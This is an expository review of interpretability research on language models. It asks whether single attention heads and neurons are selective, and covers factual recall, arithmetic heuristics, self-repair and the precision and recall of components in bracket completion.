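The estimates measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless. The table includes two neuron estimates from earlier in this history, one from OpenAI's automated descriptions and one from Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B.

| Source | What it counts | Share | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Heads with one role | 10%, or 15% with exceptions | A reader finds the head's top ten features related |
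| Xu | Heads with a recognised attention pattern | 17% to 19% | One of six patterns, tested on the top fifth of heads |
| He and colleagues | Attention units that belong to one head | About 50% | One head supplies over 90% of the output |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | Query and key pieces that belong to one head | 0% | No weight in any other head |
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Neurons with a good description | About 0.3% | Description scores at least 0.8 out of 1 |
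| Cammarata | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% | A reader's judgement, ignoring weak activations |

Part of the disagreement arises because Kissane and colleagues count the jobs each head does, whereas He and colleagues count the heads that do each job. If each of a layer's four heads did ten jobs that no other head did, every job would belong to a single head, even though each head did ten. The figures of 50% and 10% could therefore both be true of the same model.

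When studies measure the same thing, their results differ mostly because they use different standards for "one job". A head judged on ten features can fail on any of them, whereas a head labelled only by its strongest pattern cannot fail. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with two jobs of opposite sign becomes two units with one job each. He also accepts broad concepts as single jobs, whereas OpenAI's score falls whenever a short description predicts a neuron's activations badly, even if the neuron has only one job that is hard to describe.

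None of these counts measures how often a component raises a wrong token, so a head that only continued sequences would qualify as single-purpose even if it often raised the wrong token.

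## Predictions as sums of many weak contributions, 2023 to 2025

A component that often raises wrong tokens can still help a model be accurate, because the model's choice depends on the sum of all the contributions. Suppose 100 components each contribute to the right token's margin over its closest rival, and each contribution is normally distributed across inputs, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single contribution is then positive on 58% of inputs. If the contributions vary independently, their sum is positive on 98%, because adding 100 of them multiplies the mean by 100 but the standard deviation only by 10.

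The result depends heavily on independence. If any two of $n$ contributions have a correlation of $\rho$, the sum is right on a share of inputs equal to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 components are right 73% of the time, and no number of them could get past 74%. Adding more components helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

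Components can also make systematic errors that other components correct. *Summing Up the Facts*, a study of factual recall by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, gives the example of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the logit of "true" for every even number, another adds 1 for every multiple of 3, and a fixed bias adds 1.5 to "false". Only multiples of 6 get both contributions, which total 2 and exceed the bias, so the combined answer is always right. Used alone to detect multiples of 6, the two components would have precisions of only 1/3 and 1/2.

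### Recalling facts

Chughtai and colleagues looked for this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, where it usually ranked first. For each prompt, they also listed two kinds of wrong answer: other things associated with the subject, such as "Rome", and answers that would be right for a different subject, such as "Spain". They then used the logit lens to see which of these answers each component promoted.

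The researchers split each head's contribution between the words of the subject ("The Colosseum") and the words of the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if over ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the subject's words as from the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

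Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still strongly promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many possible answers and depend little on the subject. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head ranks "games" first, "soccer" sixth and "basketball" 31st, behind "ballet" and "violin". Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes left the model's average performance about the same.

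Mixed heads do both, and can favour the right answer only slightly. On the same prompt, one raised "basketball" by 1.43, "games" by 1.35 and "sports" by 1.34. Like relation heads, the feed-forward layers raised many possible answers without favouring the right one. The researchers measured the combined output of these layers, so this result doesn't show what single neurons do.

An invented example shows how such parts can produce a confident answer. Suppose "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" are the only candidates and start with equal logits. A subject head adds 4 to "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 4 to "Italy" and "Spain". Either head alone gives "Italy" a probability just under 50%, but together they give it 96%. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that promoting some wrong answers therefore does a model little harm, as long as the right one ends up with a clear lead. In the real model's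 final ranking for the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first, but both kinds of wrong answer follow it, with "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

The table gives two measures of how much each kind of component matters. The first column of figures covers the whole dataset and leaves out several components that lowered the right answer's score. The other columns show how much the loss rose on two of the relations when the researchers removed one kind of component's direct contribution to the logits.

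| Kind of component | Share of the right answer's logit | Rise in loss, "is in the country of" | Rise in loss, "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 375% | 346% |
| Feed-forward layers | 30% | 207% | 483% |

Relation heads supply 24% of the right answer's logit, but they raise "Spain" about as much as "Italy", so most of their contribution separates countries from other words and does little to separate one country from another. The losses show that all four kinds of component are useful, though not equally for every question. Removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11% on questions about the main nutrient in a food. Each removal took out a whole class of components at once, so the figures don't show how much any single head matters.

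The prompts are few, and most of their answers are common words, such as countries and sports. The pattern may also weaken in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head often picked out the right sport. The researchers suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the athlete onto the words of the relation. When they blocked that route, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete.

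### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined single neurons in arithmetic, where the possible answers are easy to list. They gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers that each model reads as single tokens. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. Activation patching showed that only six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. The most general of these heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward neurons in the second half of the model build up the answer.

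To find out how many neurons this takes, the researchers ranked them by their effect under patching and replaced the lower-ranked ones with their average activations. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough, or 3,200 in total for each operator. The averages came from other arithmetic prompts, so any constant signal that the next token should be a number survived the ablation. They scored each reduced model by the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, so a model can score almost perfectly while ranking a wrong answer slightly above the right one.

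Many of the neurons detect simple numerical patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. Some respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder on division or contains certain digits. Others respond when the two numbers are equal. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. This is noisy promotion, because even on those problems the neuron promotes about 30 wrong answers along with the correct one.

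Several neurons that each promote many numbers can together single out one. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158, the answer to 226 − 68, scores 3, and no other number scores more than 2. Real neurons follow such patterns less exactly, and some pass information about one of the numbers in the problem to later layers instead of promoting answers.

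The researchers matched neurons to heuristics automatically. For a heuristic that covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which a neuron scored highest and measured the fraction that the heuristic covers. For neurons that promote answers directly, the score was the activation multiplied by the neuron's effect on the right answer. Because both sets contain $k$ prompts, this fraction is both the neuron's precision and its recall. A neuron matched a heuristic if the fraction was at least 0.6, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

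That is a low threshold for broad heuristics. About half of all prompts begin with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would overlap with that heuristic by about 0.5. The 91% figure is good evidence that most of these neurons follow some recognisable pattern, but not that they follow it closely.

To test whether the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fitted it and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts started at 95% and fell by 29 points on average, more than on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons have low recall, staying inactive on prompts where they should respond, and because each prompt also draws on several other heuristics. When they instead removed neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt, accuracy fell much more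 than when they removed as many neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

The neurons are therefore fairly selective between sums, but less so between operators. The paper describes roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons as unique to it, based on an average overlap of 54% between pairs of operators. That overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that are in at least one of the two sets. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with a 54% overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, so on average at most 30% can be unique to one operator.

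The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. However, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on these prompts. The comparison doesn't include how much the same neurons raised the wrong answer the model gave, so it can't distinguish weak promotion of the right answer from strong promotion of a wrong one.

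### Self-repair

Chughtai and colleagues removed only direct contributions to the logits because an ordinary ablation also changes what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the leading token.

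Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from the Pile. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

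Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Self-repair can occur because a later neuron normally cancels part of what a head writes, which the researchers call erasure, even if no other component takes over the head's job. In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top repairing neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. But the neurons involved vary with the text.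 For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers in more than 16% of cases.

Layer normalisation also contributes, because ablating a head usually shrinks the divisor and so enlarges every remaining contribution. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

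Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

But this kind of repair does little to restore the right token's lead, because it also raises the logits of rival tokens. If the closest rival has a logit of 13 and the head doesn't affect it, the lead falls from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without the change in the divisor. Here normalisation repairs 58% of the damage to the right token's logit but only 6% of the damage to its lead. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

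Self-repair makes single ablations understate what a component does in the intact model. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head supplies 0.5 of the logit but an ablation suggests 0.2. They also question whether a head has a "true effect" at all if the model fully compensates for its loss, since one could call it either irrelevant or important but replaceable. They think the problem is less serious for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair, though borderline ones may be missed.

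Even without repair, removing one of many weak contributors has little effect. In the voting example, removing one of the 100 independent components lowers accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, while removing half lowers it from 98% to 92%. Removing a component can also have little effect when others are redundant with it, as with the six neurons that jointly determine a word after "an".

### Heads that depend on one another

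Erasure shows that later components respond to earlier ones, so their contributions aren't independent. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other's outputs, but training can still adjust them to work together. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Each input was two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the model to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, and one of the two labels given was always correct for the third image.

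By the end of training, every head in the second layer attended mainly to the correct label and copied it to the output, but the average weight on that label levelled off at around 0.8. To test whether sharper attention would help, the researchers lowered the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two weights, so a split of 0.8 to 0.2 becomes about 0.94 to 0.06.

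Sharpening a head improved its performance when the other second-layer heads were ablated, but often made the whole model worse when all of them were active. The heads looked alike on average, but their attention could differ considerably on individual inputs.

One possible explanation is that the heads offset one another's mistakes. Suppose that on some input, head A gives 0.6 of its attention to the wrong label and 0.4 to the right one, while head B gives 0.35 to the wrong label and 0.65 to the right one. If each head adds to a label's logit in proportion to its attention, the right label scores 0.10 higher. Halving head A's temperature changes its split to 0.69 and 0.31, and the wrong label then scores about 0.08 higher. The lower temperature may still improve head A on its own, because on most inputs the head attends more to the right label, and sharpening widens that gap too.

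The outputs in this example are still added together, but each head's usefulness depends on the others. Offsetting errors, unlike the shared errors in the voting example, can make a sum more accurate than independent errors would. With a correlation of −0.005 between each pair of contributions, the sum of the 100 components would be right 99.8% of the time. Improving one component without regard to the others could eliminate that advantage.

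Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store their many pairings of images and labels in superposition, but they call the evidence preliminary. Their model was tiny and was not trained on language. In an earlier study of a similar task with far fewer classes to learn, some of the same researchers found that the effects of induction heads did simply add together.

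## Precision and recall of components in bracket completion, 2025

Studies of factual recall and arithmetic found components that promote wrong answers along with right ones, but they did not count how often each component in a model does this. Rai and colleagues made that count for a much simpler task, closing the brackets at the end of a line of code, in work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Bracket completion suits such a count because it has only four likely answers, exactly one of which is right.

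### The task and the models

Each prompt consists of a comment, such as "#print the string 160", and an unfinished line of Python, such as "print(str(160", which the model should complete with "))". All seven models in the study have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets and split longer runs into several tokens, so Rai and colleagues divided the task into four sub-tasks, one for each token. They report that models hardly ever complete the line correctly after starting with too short a token, such as "))" on a line that needs four brackets.

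Each sub-task has 350 prompts for measuring components, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing. Within a sub-task, the prompts differ only in the number, which lies between 100 and 999, so the 1,400 measuring prompts have little variety. If a component responds in the same way to "160" and "615", these prompts amount to little more than four different ones, one for each sub-task.

The seven models have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and date from 2019 to 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. All seven got at least 99% of the one-bracket and two-bracket prompts right, but they differed widely on the three-bracket and four-bracket prompts. The table shows their accuracy on those harder prompts, and how many of their components were accurate on one sub-task or on several.

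| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Heads, one sub-task | Heads, two or more | Neurons, one sub-task | Neurons, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
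| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

### Choosing among four tokens

To measure a component's accuracy, Rai and colleagues read its output vector $h$ through the logit lens at the last position in the prompt. The component is right if it raises the correct token $t$ at least as much as any of the other three bracket tokens:

$$h \cdot u_t \ \ge\ \max_{s \neq t}\ h \cdot u_s.$$

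It counts as accurate on a sub-task if it is right on at least 70% of the prompts.

The researchers tested every attention head, but they tested a neuron only if at least one of the four bracket tokens was among the 50 tokens that its output vector raises most or the 50 that it raises least. This filter saves a lot of computation, but it can discard useful neurons. In CodeLlama's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a neuron that ranked ")))" 200th and "))))" 20,000th would separate the two well, but it would fail the filter unless ")" or "))" was in its top or bottom 50.

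Accurate components are rare. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads were accurate on at least one sub-task. The 858 accurate neurons make up about 0.24% of the model's neurons, based on 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. The paper's own total for neurons is too low, as it is for the GPT-2 models.

Rai and colleagues call most components specialised because they are accurate on a single sub-task. This holds for most of the accurate components, but the great majority of components are not accurate on any sub-task. It is also a weak sense of "specialised", because a component can meet it without distinguishing between prompts. A component that ranks the four tokens in the same order on every prompt will be right on every prompt of one sub-task and wrong on all the others. A neuron does this whenever its activation has the same sign on every prompt, because its ranking of the vocabulary is then fixed.

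By that reasoning, many more than 27 heads in CodeLlama should be accurate on exactly one sub-task. Perhaps the bracket token that most heads promote most strongly changes with the number in the prompt, or the count may have involved a further condition that the paper does not describe.

A head's accuracy on one sub-task can mean little. In GPT-2 XL, sixteen heads were accurate on four-bracket prompts, all of which the model got wrong, while nine were accurate on one-bracket prompts, all of which it got right. Fifteen of the sixteen were accurate on no other sub-task, as they would be if they favoured "))))" whatever the prompt. Rai and colleagues observe that in most models the number of accurate heads falls as the number of brackets rises, in line with the model's own performance, but GPT-2 XL doesn't fit that pattern.

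### Two heads that read the same thing

The most accurate component in the study is L30H0, head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama. It was right on nearly 100% of prompts in all four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. This comparison favours the head because it only has to rank the right token above three others, while the model must choose from its whole vocabulary. Still, L30H0 clearly distinguishes between the four kinds of prompt. It attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open.

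CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code, so the same head can be compared before and after that training. In Llama 2, L30H0 was accurate only on the two- and three-bracket sub-tasks. All seven CodeLlama heads that were accurate on more than one sub-task were already accurate on at least one in Llama 2, and six of them gained at least one more. Training on code seems to have extended heads that already helped with brackets rather than created new ones.

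An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), compares L30H0 with a less reliable head. They tested CodeLlama on a more varied set of 168 prompts. The prompts used several Python functions and contained 2 to 12 opening brackets, some of which were already closed in the longer prompts. The model had to close two brackets on 56 prompts, three on 84 and four on 28. It completed 88% of the prompts correctly, and all its mistakes were on three-bracket prompts with nine to eleven opening brackets.

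Miller and colleagues measured how much each attention head favoured the correct token over the token with one fewer bracket. L30H0 favoured the correct token whether the line needed two, three or four brackets. L27H24 favoured it when the line needed two, but favoured the shorter token when the line needed three or four. Miller and colleagues conclude that L27H24 always promotes "))".

Both heads attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, so they appear to read the same information, but they promote different tokens. L30H0 promotes the correct number of closing brackets, while L27H24 promotes "))" regardless of how many are needed. Miller and colleagues call this "incorrect knowledge association".

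None of the 168 prompts needed only one closing bracket, so "always" goes beyond the evidence. Rai and colleagues later found L27H24 accurate on both one-bracket and two-bracket prompts, so it usually ranks ")" above "))" when one bracket is enough. Together, the two papers suggest that the head distinguishes one bracket from more than one, but not two from three or four, and so is accurate on two-bracket prompts without being selective for them.

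### Noisy promotion

A neuron can be accurate on at most two of the four sub-tasks, because only the highest and lowest bracket tokens in its fixed ranking can come first. The highest comes first when the neuron's activation is positive, and the lowest when it is negative.

L19N11, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama, promotes tokens from both ends of its output vector's ranking. The token ")" is among the ten that the vector raises least, and ")))" and "))))" are among the 50 that it raises most. The neuron's activation averages −1.04 on one-bracket prompts, which reverses the ranking and promotes ")", and 1.29 on four-bracket prompts, which promotes "))))".

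L19N11 can't raise "))))" without also raising ")))". Rai and colleagues coined the term "noisy promotion" for this case. In an invented example, the neuron's output vector has static scores of −1 for ")", 0.8 for ")))" and 1 for "))))". On a four-bracket prompt, an activation of 1.29 adds 1.29 to the logit of "))))" and 1.03 to that of ")))", and subtracts 1.29 from that of ")". The correct token therefore gains 2.58 over ")" but only 0.26 over ")))", the more similar token. On a three-bracket prompt, any positive activation would raise the incorrect "))))" more than the correct ")))".

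A neuron like this distinguishes a few brackets from many, so its noise could come from a label that is too narrow, which is one possible cause of low precision. But a different label would not help the model choose between ")))" and "))))", and other components have to make that choice.

Flipping the sign of a neuron's activation is also easier in some models than in others. In CodeLlama and Llama 2, the activation is the product of two numbers that depend on the input, and it can be strongly negative. In GPT-2 and Pythia, it can't fall below about −0.17. The accuracy test ignores size, so a tiny negative activation is enough to pass, but 11 of the 17 neurons that were accurate on two sub-tasks are in CodeLlama or Llama 2.

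An attention head has no such constraint, because its output vector changes with the text. If heads promote several bracket tokens at once, this behaviour results from training rather than from a limit of the architecture.

### Counting promotions

The accuracy test asks only which bracket token a component raises most. To find out whether it also raises the others, Rai and colleagues used a separate test, in which a component promotes a token $t$ if

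$$h \cdot u_t \ \ge\ 0.5\, \max_{w}\ h \cdot u_w,$$

where $w$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. In other words, the token's logit must be at least half as high as that of the component's favourite token. A component can promote all four bracket tokens on the same prompt, or none of them.

They then measured precision and recall for each bracket token on a balanced set of prompts. Half the prompts need that token, and the other half are split equally among the other three sub-tasks. For ")))", for instance, the set would have 300 three-bracket prompts and 100 prompts each for one, two and four brackets.

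On this set of 600 prompts, a component that promotes ")))" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 300/600, or 0.5. A component that promotes it on 270 of the three-bracket prompts and 180 of the others has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 270/450, or 0.6, only slightly above the precision from promoting it every time. If L27H24 promoted "))" on every prompt that needs two or more brackets, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 300/500, also 0.6.

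A balanced set makes components look more precise than they would be in ordinary text, where any one bracket token is rarely correct. Suppose that ")))" is the right token in 1% of cases, and that the component with a precision of 0.6 still promotes it on 90% of those and on 60% of the rest. Its precision is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.6} \approx 0.015.$$

The component distinguishes the cases as well as before. In both settings, it is 1.5 times as likely to promote the token when the token is right as when it is wrong. To reach a precision of 0.9 in the second setting with the same recall, it could promote ")))" in only about one in a thousand of the wrong cases. The calculation probably exaggerates the fall in precision, because a component that often promotes ")))" on the wrong kind of bracket line may seldom promote it in prose. The balanced sets can't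 be used to check this, because they contain no prose and no code that doesn't need a closing bracket.

Rai and colleagues averaged each component's precision and recall over the four tokens and plotted one against the other. In all seven models, most heads and neurons had low precision and low recall. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The researchers gave no cut-off for "low" or "high". They described the result as a widespread lack of selectivity and concluded that predictions come from the combined effect of many unselective components rather than from a few precise ones. They also used these scores to rank heads for RASteer, a method that amplifies the more reliable ones.

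The large group with low precision and low recall is weak evidence for that conclusion, because most heads would score badly on both measures even under a strictly modular account. A handful of heads would close brackets, and the other thousand or so would do something else, such as copying names or tracking grammar, which would not require promoting the right bracket token. The modular account also predicts that a few components will be precise, so the absence of such components is stronger evidence.

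### How averaging treats a specialist

The absence of precise components may partly depend on how the scores were averaged. A head that promotes ")))" on every three-bracket prompt, and no bracket token on any other prompt, would be as specialised as possible. Its precision and recall for ")))" would both be 1. For the other three tokens, its recall would be 0 because it never promotes them, and its precision would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

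Rai and colleagues don't state how they treat an undefined precision. Software often records it as 0, in which case this head averages 0.25 on both measures and is one of the many components with low precision and low recall. If the average instead leaves out the undefined values, the head has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The table gives the averages for this head and some other invented components. These calculations are not in the paper, but they follow from the definitions.

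| Invented component | Precision, undefined counted as 0 | Precision, undefined left out | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes all four tokens on every prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Promotes the right token and one wrong one on every prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Promotes only "))", on every prompt | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Promotes only ")))", on three-bracket prompts | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
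| Promotes only the right token, on every prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The second row assumes that the wrong promotions are spread evenly over the other tokens.)

If undefined precision values count as 0, a component that promotes everything gets twice the average precision of a perfect specialist. A model could complete every line correctly using four such specialists, one for each token, and none would average above 0.25. Finding no precise components would then show only that no component is selective for most of the four tokens at once, not whether the model has specialists.

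If undefined values were left out, the result is much stronger, since any perfect specialist would appear at a precision of 1. Separate plots for each sub-task would resolve the question, because a specialist in ")))" would appear in the top corner of one plot however undefined values were handled.

The moderately noisy component in the second row of the table still scores well. It promotes one wrong token every time it promotes the right one, so only half of its promotions would be correct on an equal mixture of the four kinds of prompt. Its precision on the balanced sets is 0.75, because it promotes each wrong token on only a third of the prompts where doing so would be an error. If no component in any model had an average precision near 0.75, then either the noise usually involves more than one wrong token, or most components rarely or never promote some of the four tokens.

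### What counts as promotion

L30H0 ranks the right token first on almost every prompt, but the study found no component with high precision. A head can rank the right token first and still lack high precision if it also promotes wrong tokens past the threshold. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right token's logit, 8 to that of the closest rival and 6 to each of the other two. It ranks the right token first, but all four tokens pass the threshold of 5. If it does this on every prompt, its precision is 0.5.

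The head is still very useful, because it adds 2 more to the right token than to the next-highest token, which multiplies the odds between them by about 7. A component that added 0.2 to the right token and nothing to the rest would have perfect precision but raise those odds by only 22%. A component with low precision in this test can therefore still be helpful.

Adding the same amount to every token's logit can also change which tokens pass the threshold, although it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If a component adds 2 to ")))", 0.5 to "))))" and no more than 2 to any other token, it counts as promoting only ")))". If it adds 3 more to every token, the figures become 5 and 3.5, and it counts as promoting both. Real components could produce such a shift if the unembedding vectors share a direction, and the published test does not subtract the average logit to correct for it.

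Similar tokens are likely to pass the threshold together even without a shift. Models often give tokens with similar uses similar unembedding vectors, and ")))" and "))))" are used in very similar ways. Suppose their vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6. A head that writes exactly in the direction of ")))" then raises "))))" by 0.6 times as much. If ")))" is the token the head raises most, the head promotes both tokens, as it would with any cosine of at least 0.5.

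A head could avoid noisy promotion despite this similarity. With the same two vectors, scaled to length 1, it could write $u_{)))} - 0.6\,u_{))))}$, which adds 0.64 to ")))" and nothing to "))))". The noise would then mean either that the heads have not learned to write such contrasts or that other heads make the finer choice. Rai and colleagues don't report the cosines, so it is unclear how much of the noise comes from the similarity.

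A useful component can fail the test altogether. Suppose a component adds 4 to the right token and subtracts 5 from its rival, which strongly affects the choice between them. If it also adds 10 to an unrelated word, the right token gets less than half that amount, so the component does not count as promoting any brackets and its recall is 0. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive approach may overlook mechanisms that suppress noise.

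### Many weak components or a few strong ones

Precision and recall count promotions regardless of their size. A component that adds 0.01 to the right token's logit can have the same scores as one that adds 10, because the threshold is a fraction of each component's own maximum. Even if most components are noisy, the model may not rely on most of them, since a thousand noisy components could together contribute almost nothing while three others determine the outcome.

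Miller and colleagues measured how much each head in CodeLlama favoured the correct token over the shorter one. Their results suggest that a few heads supply most of the difference. For two-bracket prompts, L30H0 and L27H24 contributed the most.

The same researchers' later work with activation patching is also relevant. In order to compare methods, Rai and colleagues looked for the heads that CodeLlama needs for each sub-task, counting a head separately at each token position. They replaced the activations of all the other heads with values from prompts that needed a different number of brackets, and kept all the feed-forward layers intact. They then measured faithfulness by

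$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{corrupt}}}{N_{\text{model}} - N_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $N$ is the right token's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, measured in the reduced model, in the full model, and on the altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the reduced model favours the right token as much as the full model does.

For three brackets, five heads gave a faithfulness of 0.97. Reaching about 0.95 took 31 heads for one bracket and 23 for two, while four brackets needed 152 heads to reach 0.91. These circuits are small compared with the model's 1,024 heads at every position. As in the arithmetic study, however, a high score doesn't guarantee the right answer. Because the feed-forward layers stayed intact, the result doesn't show whether the neurons' contribution is concentrated in a few neurons or spread across many.

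So the claim that many unselective components make the prediction together is better supported for the harder sub-task than for the easier ones, and is largely untested for neurons. A direct test would weight each component's promotions by how much they add to the correct token's lead.

The logit lens misses indirect effects, so an early head that finds the last open function call and passes its position to L30H0 could count as unselective even if L30H0 could not work without it. Rai and colleagues chose to study only the last step because every computation has to reach the output through it. That is a reasonable way to find where wrong tokens enter the sum, but it can't show that the components behind that step lack clear roles.

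### What single components can reveal in theory

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, had already used brackets to show the limits of studying components one at a time. They worked with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. They call a method "myopic" if it examines individual parts of a network, such as one attention pattern or weight matrix, without considering the rest.

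Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can predict the next closing bracket without a head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Attending to that bracket is a natural way to make the prediction, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so. Wen and colleagues considered two-layer models in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A completed pair of brackets should not affect the prediction, so what the second layer adds for the opening bracket has to cancel what it adds for the closing one. Under some technical conditions, a model can predict perfectly on strings of any length only if matching brackets cancel in this way. Many attention patterns allow this, including one that spreads attention evenly over all the tokens so far.

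The string "[()" shows how attention spread evenly over the tokens can work. If "[" adds a vector $a$, "(" adds a vector $b$, and ")" subtracts $b$, the total is $a$. This represents the unclosed "[", so the model can predict "]" as the next closing bracket. Averaging over the tokens makes the total smaller as the string gets longer, but layer normalisation rescales it. The contribution from "(" alone would favour the wrong closing bracket, but the contribution from ")" cancels it. The attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, so the brackets can't be inferred from it.

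Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last unmatched bracket. The researchers compared pairs of models by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Across 40 random starting points, the average difference was 2.20 for models with information about token positions and 2.27 for models without it. Randomly generated attention patterns differed by 2.85, so models that had learned the same task differed almost as much as random patterns. The average difference was only 0.24 for models with one fixed version of the simple first layer, which suggests that tighter constraints on the architecture can make attention patterns more consistent.

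They also proved that setting some weights to zero in a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can almost certainly make it closely approximate either of two smaller transformers that do different things. This can be done while keeping any one chosen weight matrix identical in both versions, so nobody could tell from that matrix alone which function the network computes.

These results apply most directly to methods based on inspecting attention patterns or weights. Rai and colleagues use such methods when they filter neurons by their output vectors alone and when they describe L30H0 by where it attends. The results apply less directly to precision and recall, which are calculated from what components write on given prompts. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't rule out finding interpretable attention patterns or understanding a particular model's circuits.

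The researchers found that performance was related to a property of the whole computation rather than of any one part. Among models with the simple first layer, those in which completed pairs cancelled more fully were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, around 16 times as long as their training strings. Accuracy on these long strings improved when the researchers added a term to the training loss that encouraged this cancellation.

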